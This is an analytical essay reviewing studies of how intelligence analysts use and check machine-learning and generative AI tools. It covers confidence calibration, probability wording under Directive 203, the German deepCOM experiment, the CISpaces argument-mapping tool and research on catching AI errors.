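The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security is part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In 2022 the Centre published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta, on what analysts need before they can trust machine learning. The team consulted stakeholders, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, so the findings describe what people say they need, which may differ from what would help them catch errors.

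The study found that explanations of machine-learning systems tended to focus on the mathematics. Data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different explanations, so the study recommended tailoring each one to its reader's expertise. It also recommended a standard vocabulary for discussing machine learning, support from data scientists, and a role for analysts in testing both the models and the screens that display their output. Knack told UKAuthority that one challenge was giving users the right amount of technical information about a model's performance to maintain an appropriate level of trust.

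The experiments suggest a way for an agency to test how much information about a tool's confidence analysts should see. It could show one group only the confidence score, a second group the score and the tool's past accuracy on similar images, and a third group neither, then count how many wrong labels each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects.

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that it is still unclear how analysts use uncertainty information from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. It sets out a plan to interview analysts from one high-stakes setting about the uncertainty in their work and to show them several model outputs that display uncertainty. Such interviews could reveal that an analyst reads "90%" as a statement about the event rather than the label,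 but they would not measure how often analysts accept a wrong label.

### Putting the uncertainty into words

Once the analyst has decided how much to believe the label, she has to choose a phrase to express that probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives US analysts seven ranges, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). "Likely" covers 55 to 80% and "very likely" covers 80 to 95%. If she reports only that the aircraft is a bomber, she will write "very likely" if she uses the uncorrected score of 90%, but she should write "likely" because the true figure is 70%.

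The phrase "very likely" is also less precise than a percentage. Events with probabilities of 81% and 94% are both "very likely", although the first is about three times as likely as the second not to happen.

The mistake can disappear from view when she moves from the aircraft to the minister's question. Suppose that if the aircraft is a bomber, there is an 80% chance that the neighbour has moved a unit (it might only be visiting for an air show). If it is not a bomber, there is still a 10% chance. The correct calculation gives

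$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.59$$

and the uncorrected score gives

$$0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.73$$

Both figures fall within the range for "likely", so a supervisor reviewing the draft would see the same sentence either way. Nobody would have reason to ask about the software, even though it is wrong three times as often as the analyst believes.

Under Directive 203, analysts also must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "We have high confidence that the neighbour has likely moved a unit" may confuse the two. Analysts can instead tell the minister in one sentence that a unit has likely moved, and in another that this judgement depends heavily on one satellite image.

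#### Many measurements, one rating

The Centre's second study, by Hughes and colleagues, asked how analysts should communicate intelligence derived partly or wholly from AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The team reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise for senior decision-makers.

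Hughes and colleagues propose reducing the technical detail in stages:

1. The analyst receives several measurements of the model's performance, along with information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. She summarises these as the model's accuracy and its consistency over time.
3. She combines accuracy and consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating.
4. The rating helps her choose a phrase from Britain's Probability Yardstick, which links phrases to ranges of probability, and write a separate statement of analytic confidence.

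The measurements might include *precision*, the share of "bomber" labels that are right, and *recall*, the share of real bombers that the software finds. Condensing these measurements saves the minister from having to interpret them. Analysts already condense their doubts about human sources in a similar way.

It also depends heavily on which accuracy measure is used. The hypothetical software that scanned 10,000 parked aircraft had an overall accuracy of about 99% but a precision of about 8%, so a rating based on overall accuracy would badly mislead the analyst about a "bomber" label. The rating should instead show how often the software is right when it gives that label in similar images of a similar airfield.

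The rating affects both the probability phrase and the statement of analytic confidence, so analysts would need to keep its two uses apart. A known error rate belongs in the probability, while doubt about whether that rate applies to this image belongs in the analytic confidence. An analyst who lowered both because of a single poor rating might make well-tested but fallible software look like untested software.

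### Can AI meet the American standards?

The first of Directive 203's nine tradecraft standards requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methodologies. The second requires them to express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgements. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, asked what a generative AI tool would have to do to satisfy two other standards, which require analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements and to consider alternative explanations. McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard.

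His running example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as "the subject drove evasively" has replaced facts with an interpretation. To meet the standard, it would have to do the following:

- quote the surveillance report accurately and cite it, so that the analyst can find the original and reproduce the result
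- label "evasive" as an interpretation and cite a source on what counter-surveillance driving looks like
- keep its assumptions consistent, but revise them if a later report shows that someone else was driving
- offer a plausible alternative explanation, with its assumptions, and explain why it is less convincing

McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do all this, but his test is a list of requirements, and he reports no results from running a tool against it. He chose these two standards partly because a simple tool and a sample set of documents would be enough to test them.

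Some of the requirements are easier to check than others. An analyst can compare a quotation with the original in seconds, but it is much harder to find out whether the assumptions a language model lists are the ones that shaped its answer, since it can write a reasonable list either way. McMahon also wants tools to follow the explainability principles of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which requires an explanation to reflect the process that produced the output. A well-organised answer could pass a format review and still fail to meet that principle.

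A tool or a human analyst could meet all of McMahon's requirements and still state uncertainty inaccurately, so an agency would need to test this separately. It could have the tool make several hundred judgements on closed cases, sort them by probability phrase and check whether 55 to 80% of those marked "likely" were correct.

#### Who answers for the judgement?

McMahon, like Hughes and colleagues, concludes that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment. Hughes and colleagues say this responsibility includes evaluating the AI's error rates and other technical measurements. But McMahon points out that analysts may not know when or how AI helped produce the findings they rely on. An analyst who receives only a finished translation, with no mention of software, cannot evaluate the translation program's error rate. Analysts can meet this responsibility only if information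 about the tool accompanies its output.

He proposes adding language to Directive 203 that would require analysts to rely on their own judgement when they use generative AI, and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The requirement would not cover the large volumes of data that machines process earlier. He also suggests a standing working group on AI and analytic standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee imagines how analysts will use an AI tool in a crisis and another works out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure.

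#### What has changed in the standards

The January 2015 version of Directive 203 replaced the June 2007 *Analytic Standards* of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Later technical amendments have been narrow. One updated the directive to reflect a 2022 decision on who leads the intelligence agencies' analytic ombuds officers, and another requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards, but neither deals with AI.

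The rules on sourcing have changed more. Directive 206, on sourcing in finished products, also dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list. In December 2024 ODNI issued a new standard under it for citing publicly available and commercial information. ExecutiveGov reported that the new standard covers services that use AI and replaces a 2017 document that was not public. Jason Barrett, ODNI's head of open-source intelligence, described the standard in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* as the first of several updates to guidance.

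A citation identifies a claim's source, but not how likely the claim is to be right. In 2026, The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* still listed how much confidence to place in machine-generated insights as an open question. It reported that, according to the CIA's deputy director, analysts were already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite them. ODNI's planned AI policy framework could settle some of this.

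### What the reader understands

A phrase that is correct under the standard can still mislead. Sherman Kent, a historian who shaped the CIA's methods of analysis, learned this after a 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

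Directive 203's ranges were supposed to prevent this, but they work only if readers know them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the directive's phrases on 924 people online. Without any guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range was printed in brackets directly after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", this rose to 66%, which still left about a third of interpretations wrong. A table one click away or a pop-up brought no substantial improvement. Ministers may know the terms better than the public does, but printing the numbers takes little effort.

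The phrases themselves may also need revising. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls on US agencies to rethink how they express probability, so that the approach is useful to readers and practical for analysts.

#### Sixteen officials and a fictional classifier

To see how decision-makers respond to AI-derived intelligence, Hughes and colleagues gave 16 senior British officials a simulated crisis about election security. The officials received assessments based on output from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

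The officials scrutinised intelligence that drew on AI much more than is usual for other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could check. A minority wanted details such as how the model had been trained and how it had performed in the past. They generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify that something had happened than to determine why. They saw its output as a good reason to start an investigation but not as enough, on its own, for high-stakes action.

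Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". A technical caveat can therefore leave fewer people able to challenge a judgement.

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which the main report makes sense to any reader and technical annexes are available on request. They also recommend basic training for decision-makers, short expert briefings before high-stakes meetings and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems. One interviewee said that a report has failed if its reader needs any skill to interpret it. Hughes and colleagues think readers may still need some technical understanding, and cite evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and charts when he was prime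 minister.

The exercise had few participants, who knew researchers were watching them, and it did not measure whether their scrutiny helped them tell correct AI findings from wrong ones. Asking for more assurance is sensible only if the assurance helps distinguish good output from bad. Accreditation can show that a tool met a minimum standard, but not that a new image resembles the ones used in testing. It could also have the same effect as the "extensively tested" label in the West Point experiment, which swayed cadets even though the labeled advice was no better.

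Corroboration has a similar weakness. If the analyst looked at the aircraft only because the software had labelled it a bomber, her agreement is not independent evidence. Hughes and colleagues warn of this kind of anchoring, in which an early AI report of an imminent attack continues to shape decision-makers' sense of the threat after human analysts have judged the risk lower. A minister who asks for corroboration should also ask whether the second source knew what the software had found.

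#### Whether to mention the machine

Participants in the interviews and focus groups generally agreed that most finished reports need to say, at most, that AI was used. If AI only helped to check a source, mentioning it could burden the reader for no benefit. One interviewee worried that details about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and discard other sources. The exercise suggests the opposite risk, since the officials treated AI-derived intelligence with unusual suspicion.

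Hughes and colleagues want official guidance on when to disclose the use of AI, and say disclosure should depend on how far the judgement rests on AI. An analyst can apply this by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if the machine's output were wrong. The machine's label hardly matters if the report of a bomber unit also rests on two informants and an intercepted order. But if the report rests on a single image marked "bomber, 90%", the minister needs to know that software made the identification and that such labels are right about 70% of the time.

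## What AI tools add to analysts' assessments

Most analysts work with text as well as images. They search reports, extract facts, compare conflicting accounts and write down what probably happened. Software can help with each step, and the best way to measure how much it helps is to compare assessments people produce with and without it.

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) report such a test in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. Their participants were active-duty soldiers training for intelligence work. They were students on a master's programme in intelligence and security studies at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces.

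### Fifty articles in thirty minutes

On 4 April 2017, sarin gas killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in an opposition stronghold in north-western Syria. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a store or factory where insurgents kept sarin. The United States responded by firing cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield.

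The soldiers had to brief a military leader on these events using 50 news articles, all of which contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, for example in stock market news, and the rest were unrelated to it.

Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned 14 soldiers to use deepCOM, a tool with three AI functions:

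- a search that answers a whole question and cites its sources
- summaries that shorten each paragraph to one sentence
- labels that mark the times, places, organisations and people in a text

The other 15 soldiers used the same screen with these functions switched off. They had a keyword search that ranked articles by how often the search terms appeared, and they saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

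Both groups had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, grouped into six tasks. They answered each question in a few key points and cited at least one source. They then had five minutes to judge how likely certain statements were and how confident they felt.

Seven military intelligence experts, with an average of 21.5 years' service, did the same work without AI or a time limit. Nitzl and colleagues used the experts' answers as the standard for scoring.

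| Task | Type of answer | AI group | Keyword group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, factual | 3.57 | 2.47 | 0.002 |
| 3 | Short, factual | 3.57 | 2.13 | <0.001 |
| 4 | Factual, more complex | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.061 |
| 6, first part | Factual, more complex | 3.21 | 1.40 | 0.053 |
| 2 | Longer, argued | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.365 |
| 5 | Longer, argued | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
| 6, second part | Longer, argued | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.378 |
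| All tasks | | 18.21 | 11.47 | 0.007 |

The AI group's total was nearly 60% higher. The gains were clearest on questions with short answers, such as who controlled the area ("insurgents"). The differences were not statistically significant on questions that called for an argument. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit of AI shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

#### Probabilities and confidence

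In the second part, the soldiers rated statements such as "Syria will admit responsibility under international pressure" on NATO's five-point scale, which runs from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". The AI group's ratings differed from the experts' average by 0.85 and the keyword group's by 1.04, apparently in steps on the scale, so the AI group was closer by about a fifth of a step.

This result is less secure than the difference in total scores. Nitzl and colleagues report p = 0.047, but they used a likelihood ratio test, which tends to give slightly low p-values with small samples. An ordinary t-test on the same averages gives about 0.06. The AI group was significantly closer to the experts on two of the six tasks. For one of them, Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the AI group knew more about the American strike because it had got further through the sources. If so, the tool helped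 soldiers learn relevant facts rather than weigh them.

The AI group was no more confident than the keyword group. Both averaged about 2.0 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that the time limit made the soldiers doubt whether they had seen everything important. Similar answers from the two groups are reasonable, because the question asked how confident they were "given the quality of the information available" and both had the same 50 articles. The fluent answers from the AI search did not make the soldiers feel that their evidence was better, which is mildly reassuring.

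### When the right answer is "none"

Two of the 21 questions were trick questions, and the AI search answered both wrongly. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American strike, and the right answer was "none". The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and the right answer was "nothing".

Nitzl and colleagues explain that the search always finds some passage that could answer the question. Similarly, software that has only two labels for aircraft must give one of them to a plywood decoy. The wording of a question can make this problem worse, as when "Which other nations took part?" implies that some did.

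Such errors matter because decision-makers often need to know that something is absent. If the minister asks which air-defence units accompanied the bombers, "none" might mean that the aircraft are only visiting. The question about a conventional explosion was also sensitive. All the governments involved accepted that gas had escaped, so a search that returns signs of an explosion without gas supports an account that none of them was defending.

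The tool cited its sources, so the soldiers could have checked its answers. Nitzl and colleagues treat the errors as a fault in the tool and do not count how many soldiers repeated them. But they report that the AI group scored higher than the keyword group on every question but one, so the AI group must have done better on at least one of the trick questions. Some soldiers in that group therefore did not simply copy the tool's answer.

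The soldiers may have noticed the labelling function's mistakes more quickly than mistakes in written answers. Three had planned to use the labels to find relevant articles but gave up because of errors such as people being labelled as places. That kind of error is obvious at a glance, whereas a reader has to check a well-written answer against its attached source.

The summaries had a different safeguard. The designers made the model shorten sentences mainly by deleting parts of them, because it tended to add things it had learned in training when it summarised in its own words. This makes inventions less likely, but deleting a phrase such as "according to the opposition" can still present a claim as fact.

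Nitzl and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2024, so current models may be better at recognising when the sources contain no answer. An agency would have to test this on its own tool by mixing questions whose answer is "none" with ordinary ones.

### How far the German result goes

The experiment included only 29 soldiers, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the AI group's true advantage between about 2 and 12 points. The experiment tested the three functions together, so it cannot show which of them helped, and it used only one scenario. The soldiers rated the summaries highest for military analysis, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the search and 3.1 for the labels.

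The experiment by Nitzl and colleagues doesn't show that AI fails to help with complex questions. They first sorted the tasks by how significant the differences were, then looked for what the tasks in each group had in common. With only seven results, this can easily turn up a pattern that is due to chance. The AI group also scored about 70% higher than the keyword group on two of the three argued tasks, a larger proportional gain than on either short factual task. The gains were smaller in points, though, and with so few participants, the scores varied too much to give a clear answer.

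Time pressure may also explain part of the pattern. Both groups answered fewer questions towards the end, as the 25 minutes ran out, and two of the three argued tasks came late. A soldier who never reaches a question presumably gets the same score as one who answers it wrongly. As Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge, the totals combine speed with accuracy, so readers can't tell from them whether the AI group made fewer mistakes or just reached more questions.

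The choice of articles made keyword search look worse than it might in practice. Every article contained "Syria" and "poison gas", so the two most obvious search terms could not separate the useful articles from the distractions. But Nitzl and colleagues say that military analysts usually have only keyword search for their secure databases, and they expect it to work much less well with thousands of reports than with 50.

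#### Agreement with the experts

The marking scheme gives points for agreeing with seven experts who read the same 50 articles. Agreeing with them probably means being right on a question such as who controlled the town, but it may not when the question is whether Syria will carry out another gas attack. If the experts all misjudged the Syrian government in the same way, a soldier who judged it correctly would lose marks. On two questions the AI group averaged as many points as the experts, but the scheme could not show whether any soldier gave a better answer than the experts did.

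Nitzl and colleagues could have checked some of the predictions against later events, since the attack took place years before the experiment. Even a small test like this would have measured accuracy directly.

#### Time saved

The study stopped both groups of soldiers after 30 minutes, whether they used AI or keyword search, while the experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Nitzl and colleagues infer that AI can save time by comparing the AI group with the experts, but the same comparison would also credit keyword search with saving more than three hours.

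To measure time saved, researchers would have to let both groups work until their answers were equally good. If the keyword group had kept earning points at the same rate, it would have needed about 40 minutes to match the AI group's score at 25 minutes. That suggests a saving of about 15 minutes, but the rate might well have changed as the soldiers got to know the articles. The AI group rated the gain in speed at 3.9 out of 5, but nobody in the group had done the task both ways, so the rating is only an opinion.

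One of the four authors, Sascha Krstanovic, worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The team declared no commercial or financial conflict of interest, and random assignment guards the comparison against some kinds of bias. A second experiment by researchers with no ties to the AI industry would still be more useful than a larger one by the same team.

### Mapping competing explanations

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) calls "sensemaking" the heart of analysts' work. Sensemaking includes forming hypotheses, judging between competing interpretations and assessing confidence. DeepCOM mostly helps earlier, when the analyst is still looking for facts.

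*Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes CISpaces, a tool for the later stage. CISpaces does not rely on a language model, and Toniolo and colleagues designed it with professional analysts. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the research.

Their example takes place in the fictional city of Kish, where people and livestock fall ill and a pumping station explodes. Bacteria in the water may have reacted with chlorine and released an explosive gas. Alternatively, someone may have planted a bomb containing toxic chemicals, which then poisoned the water. An analyst would work through the case like this:

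1. She drags each relevant report into a workspace, where it becomes a box, and adds boxes for her own claims.
2. She draws a green link from evidence to the conclusion it supports, and a red link between statements that conflict.
3. She can label a green link with a common pattern of reasoning, such as "expert opinion" or "cause and effect". Each pattern comes with critical questions. If a laboratory has reported bacteria in the water, one question is how credible the laboratory is.
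4. When she selects a question, the software adds the unfavourable answer to the map as an objection. The bacteria claim then has no support until she gives a reason to trust the laboratory.
5. The software calculates which statements can stand together and marks each as supported or unsupported under each hypothesis.

#### What the software computes

The software treats each chain from evidence to conclusion as an argument and works out which arguments attack which. It then looks for every set of arguments $S$ that meets three conditions:

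- No argument in $S$ attacks another argument in $S$.
- Whenever an argument attacks a member of $S$, some member of $S$ attacks it back.
- No larger set containing $S$ meets the first two conditions.

Each such set is one hypothesis. For instance, let $g$ be the argument that gas caused the explosion and $b$ the argument that a bomb did. The two arguments attack each other, so they can't belong to the same set, but each can defend itself. The software therefore reports two hypotheses, $\{g\}$ and $\{b\}$.

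Now suppose an engineer reports that the station had stopped using chlorine. This report is a new argument $c$ that attacks the gas argument $g$. Nothing attacks $c$, so $g$ can no longer be defended, and $\{b, c\}$ is the only hypothesis left.

The calculation shows the analyst which information each hypothesis depends on. In the example given by Toniolo and colleagues, the software first finds three hypotheses. One is that the illness came from contaminated supplies handed out by the emergency services, based on a report that they may have been using local water. The software's record of sources shows that this report was based on a document about a year old. Once the analyst adds this objection, two hypotheses remain. In one, a bomb caused both the explosion and the illness. In the other, gas caused the explosion and the illness is unexplained, so she knows what to investigate next.

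An analyst can also see why the software dropped a hypothesis, which is harder with a language model.

#### What the calculation leaves out

CISpaces shows which explanations are consistent with the arguments on the map, but not how likely they are. In the invented example, the bomb hypothesis remains consistent with them even if bombs at pumping stations are extremely rare and faulty pumps are common. One of the critical questions is whether there are other possible causes, but the analyst has to think of the faulty pump herself.

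The software also turns numbers into yes-or-no evidence. Toniolo and colleagues imagine asking ten residents about the temperature of their cold tap water. An average of 20°C or more counts as evidence of contamination, and a lower average counts against it. The answers average 21.1°C but range from 17 to 25°C, so another ten residents could fairly easily have given the opposite result. The evidence would look the same on the map if the average had been 30°C.

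A "bomber" label that is right 70% of the time would pose a similar problem. The analyst could add it as a statement and attach an objection about the software's error rate, but she would still have to work out the probability herself.

#### Six analysts and a ten-minute video

Toniolo and colleagues asked six expert analysts from Britain and the United States to evaluate CISpaces. The analysts watched a ten-minute video demonstration rather than using it themselves, then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions.

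Most of the analysts' ratings were favourable. They agreed that the tool was relevant to their work and could make analysis more robust. In the open answers, they liked seeing where each hypothesis had support, following a colleague's reasoning, and having a record of where information came from. One analyst explained that a single piece of information can arrive in several versions and look like several independent pieces.

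The analysts' main worry was time. One expected that writing out every box and link would make the work take ten times as long, and added that "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Another thought the tool might be better for training. Several saw a use for it in long-term strategic analysis or in complex problems with many analysts.

Toniolo and colleagues conclude that their methods "advance performance in intelligence analysis" and that the drawbacks of their tool, CISpaces, come from poor integration with agencies' existing systems, not from the methods. The evaluation can't support the first claim, because nobody analysed anything with the tool. It produced six favourable opinions about a video, which are a reason to run a trial. The second claim is also doubtful, because the analysts' complaint about time concerns the method. An analyst who wants the software to check her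 reasoning has to write that reasoning down, however well the tool connects to other systems. Five other analysts, whom the team consulted before building CISpaces, had said that a new tool should above all save them time.

A language model could now draft the map from the reports, saving the analyst much of the typing. She would then need to check that each box matched its source and that no important objection was missing. She might also miss gaps in the arguments that she would have noticed while building the map herself.

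### More sources, larger errors

Like intelligence analysts, financial analysts gather incomplete information and write reports about what will happen. They also find out whether they were right. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied what happened to financial analysts' reports after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023.

Analysts who adopted the platform used 40% more distinct sources, covered 34% more topics and used 25% more advanced methods. Their reports were also more timely, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. A supervisor who judged the reports by sourcing, breadth and speed would have thought the platform was a success.

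Xue and colleagues considered several reasons for the loss of accuracy. They measured how repetitive the reports' vocabulary was to test whether the extra material was machine-written padding. Accuracy fell no further in the quicker reports, which suggests that the cause was not analysts rushing their reports out without checking them. *Generative AI for Analysts* concludes that the most likely cause is limited processing capacity, because the analysts had more information than they could combine into a sound judgement. This explanation fits the finding that errors were worst among analysts with heavy workloads.

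Nobody randomly assigned the platform to analysts, so something else about its users may have changed at the same time. Xue and colleagues' placebo tests linked the effect specifically to FactSet's AI. A second limitation is that their study covers an early generation of tools. It still deserves attention from intelligence agencies because it scored analysts' judgements against events rather than other people's opinions.

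The results may differ from those of the German experiment because the two tools had different effects on how much people read. DeepCOM helped soldiers find the useful third of a fixed set of 50 articles, whereas FactSet's platform led analysts to draw on more sources than before. If that is the reason, the same search tool could help an analyst who is short of time and harm one who uses it to add ten more sources to a finished draft.

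### Quality is easier to measure than accuracy

Other recent trials of language models in written analysis mostly measure speed and quality. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), from the Central Bank of Ireland, reports a preregistered experiment with document and data tasks. On the document understanding task, people with generative AI improved their completion time by 34% over a control group, and human evaluators scored their answers 17% higher. The evidence across both kinds of task was mixed.

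The British government also measured speed and quality when it compared evidence reviews that researchers produced with and without AI tools, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025). The reviews covered how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. These measures suit a review of published research, but a well-organised and well-sourced intelligence assessment can still reach the wrong conclusion, and an evaluator who doesn't know the truth may give it a high score.

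An experiment with undergraduates gives some support to the idea that AI helps more with facts than with arguments. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had students learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test they then took without help, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain was still there a week later, but AI made little difference to the quality of the essays. Students are very different from working analysts, but this experiment independently found the same pattern as the German one.

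The comparison also depends on what people would use instead of AI. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who had a language model's answer and did their own web research answered difficult questions correctly 73 to 74% of the time. Ten people with web search alone were right 73% of the time. A group of ten is too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points either way, but the result suggests that an ordinary search engine may also bring some of the gains credited to AI.

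*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) uses a task closer to intelligence work, in which the aim is to identify possible terrorist activity from ten documents. The researchers use an answer key to score both the facts extracted and the hypotheses proposed. But they compare language models with untrained people recruited online, so the study tests whether a model can replace a novice and doesn't measure whether it helps an analyst.

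Measurements of how often these tools invent things are also scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for analysing publicly available information, found only one in the studies it reviewed, a rate of 4% in a system that retrieves documents before answering. That sounds low, but if it applied independently to each statement, a report with 20 machine-written statements would have a 56% chance of containing at least one invention:

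$$1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 0.56$$

#### Pointing analysts to what they missed

America's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity is developing software to help analysts as they draft reports. According to the agency's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis*, the software should point them to important evidence they have not considered and help them determine which explanation has the strongest support.

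IARPA illustrates the need with the case of "Curveball", a source who fabricated claims about Iraqi mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored evidence against his story, and evidence that he was lying did not reach policymakers. Software that finds overlooked reports would help an analyst who had never seen that evidence. It would help less if the analyst had read the evidence and dismissed it, and it would not help a policymaker whose briefing left the evidence out.

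## How people catch or miss machine errors

Suppose a language model summarises five reports about an airfield near the border and wrongly concludes that a bomber unit has arrived. To correct the error, an analyst has to suspect the summary, check it against independent evidence, decide whether she or the model is mistaken, and record the fix so that the error does not recur.

### Four steps to a correction

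Fluent output gives an analyst little reason for suspicion. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents accepted plausible results without examining them closely, and realised this only in hindsight. Having an answer at hand may also suppress doubt. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice answered "I don't know" 35% of the time and were right 27% of the time. For people with advice, the figures were 1% and 7%. A cash incentive for accuracy raised the advised group's "I don't know" answers only to 7%.

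Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. An analyst who checks only when she feels unsure will miss these errors.

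Suspicion helps only if it leads to a good check. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw such evidence but misread it.

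A useful check is one that a wrong output is much less likely to pass than a right one. If a share $w$ of outputs is wrong, and wrong and right outputs pass the check with probabilities $q_w$ and $q_r$, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{w\,q_w}{w\,q_w + (1-w)\,q_r}$$

Suppose 10% of machine-written summaries are wrong, and an analyst approves 98% of the correct ones however she checks them. If she only rereads each summary for contradictions, she might approve 90% of the wrong ones, and about 9% of the summaries she approves would be wrong. If she checks them against the original reports and approves only 20% of the wrong ones, that figure drops to about 2%. She could truthfully label the product "reviewed by an analyst" in both cases.

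Asking a second language model is quicker than opening the reports, but it may be a very weak check. *GhostCite* (2026) had 13 models judge whether 100 references were valid, half of them invalid. With online search switched on, the models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best model scored 56%, because it flagged every invalid reference but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. Newer models may do better, and an agency could find out by testing them on references it has already checked.

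People who are willing to overrule a machine can still fail at the third step, deciding who is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of what they rejected was right.

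People may also judge a machine's advice by whether it matches their own opinion. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations about crime scenarios and found that the officers tended to accept those that matched their own judgement. People who do this are unlikely to give up a right answer because a machine contradicts it, but they also miss the machine's corrections when they are wrong.

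Correction fails when an analyst fixes her own draft but leaves the error elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "contamination" for an error that a system stores and reuses, and "cascade" for one that affects several later events. It proposes measuring whether a system keeps a wrong item, uses it and later retracts it. If a faulty summary of airfield reports has gone into a shared database, another analyst's model may later retrieve it as evidence. A useful record would therefore list the error, the evidence that exposed it and every product that drew on it. Such a record contains only the errors that somebody caught, so an agency that used it to estimate a tool's reliability would overestimate it.

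### What the output can reveal

How an analyst can catch an error depends on what kind it is. In the airfield summary, four kinds might look like this:

| Kind of error | Example | Signs in the output | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A sixth report, which does not exist, describes eleven bombers | Sometimes an odd detail or reference | A search for the report |
| Omitted evidence | One informant said the aircraft were plywood, and the summary leaves this out | Usually none | All the reports, including those the summary doesn't cite |
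| Wrong attribution | The summary credits a satellite image with an informant's claim | Rarely any | The cited source |
| Faulty inference | "The hangars are full, so the unit will stay" | Often visible, if the summary states its reasons | The argument itself, then the sources for its premises |

The wording of a reference can help show whether a language model invented it. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten language models against three scholarly databases, then trained a simple classifier to spot invented references from their wording alone. Given one invented and one real reference, the classifier would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for references from models not included in its training data. That is good enough to choose which references to look up first, but the classifier would still rate some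 invented references as less suspicious than real ones.

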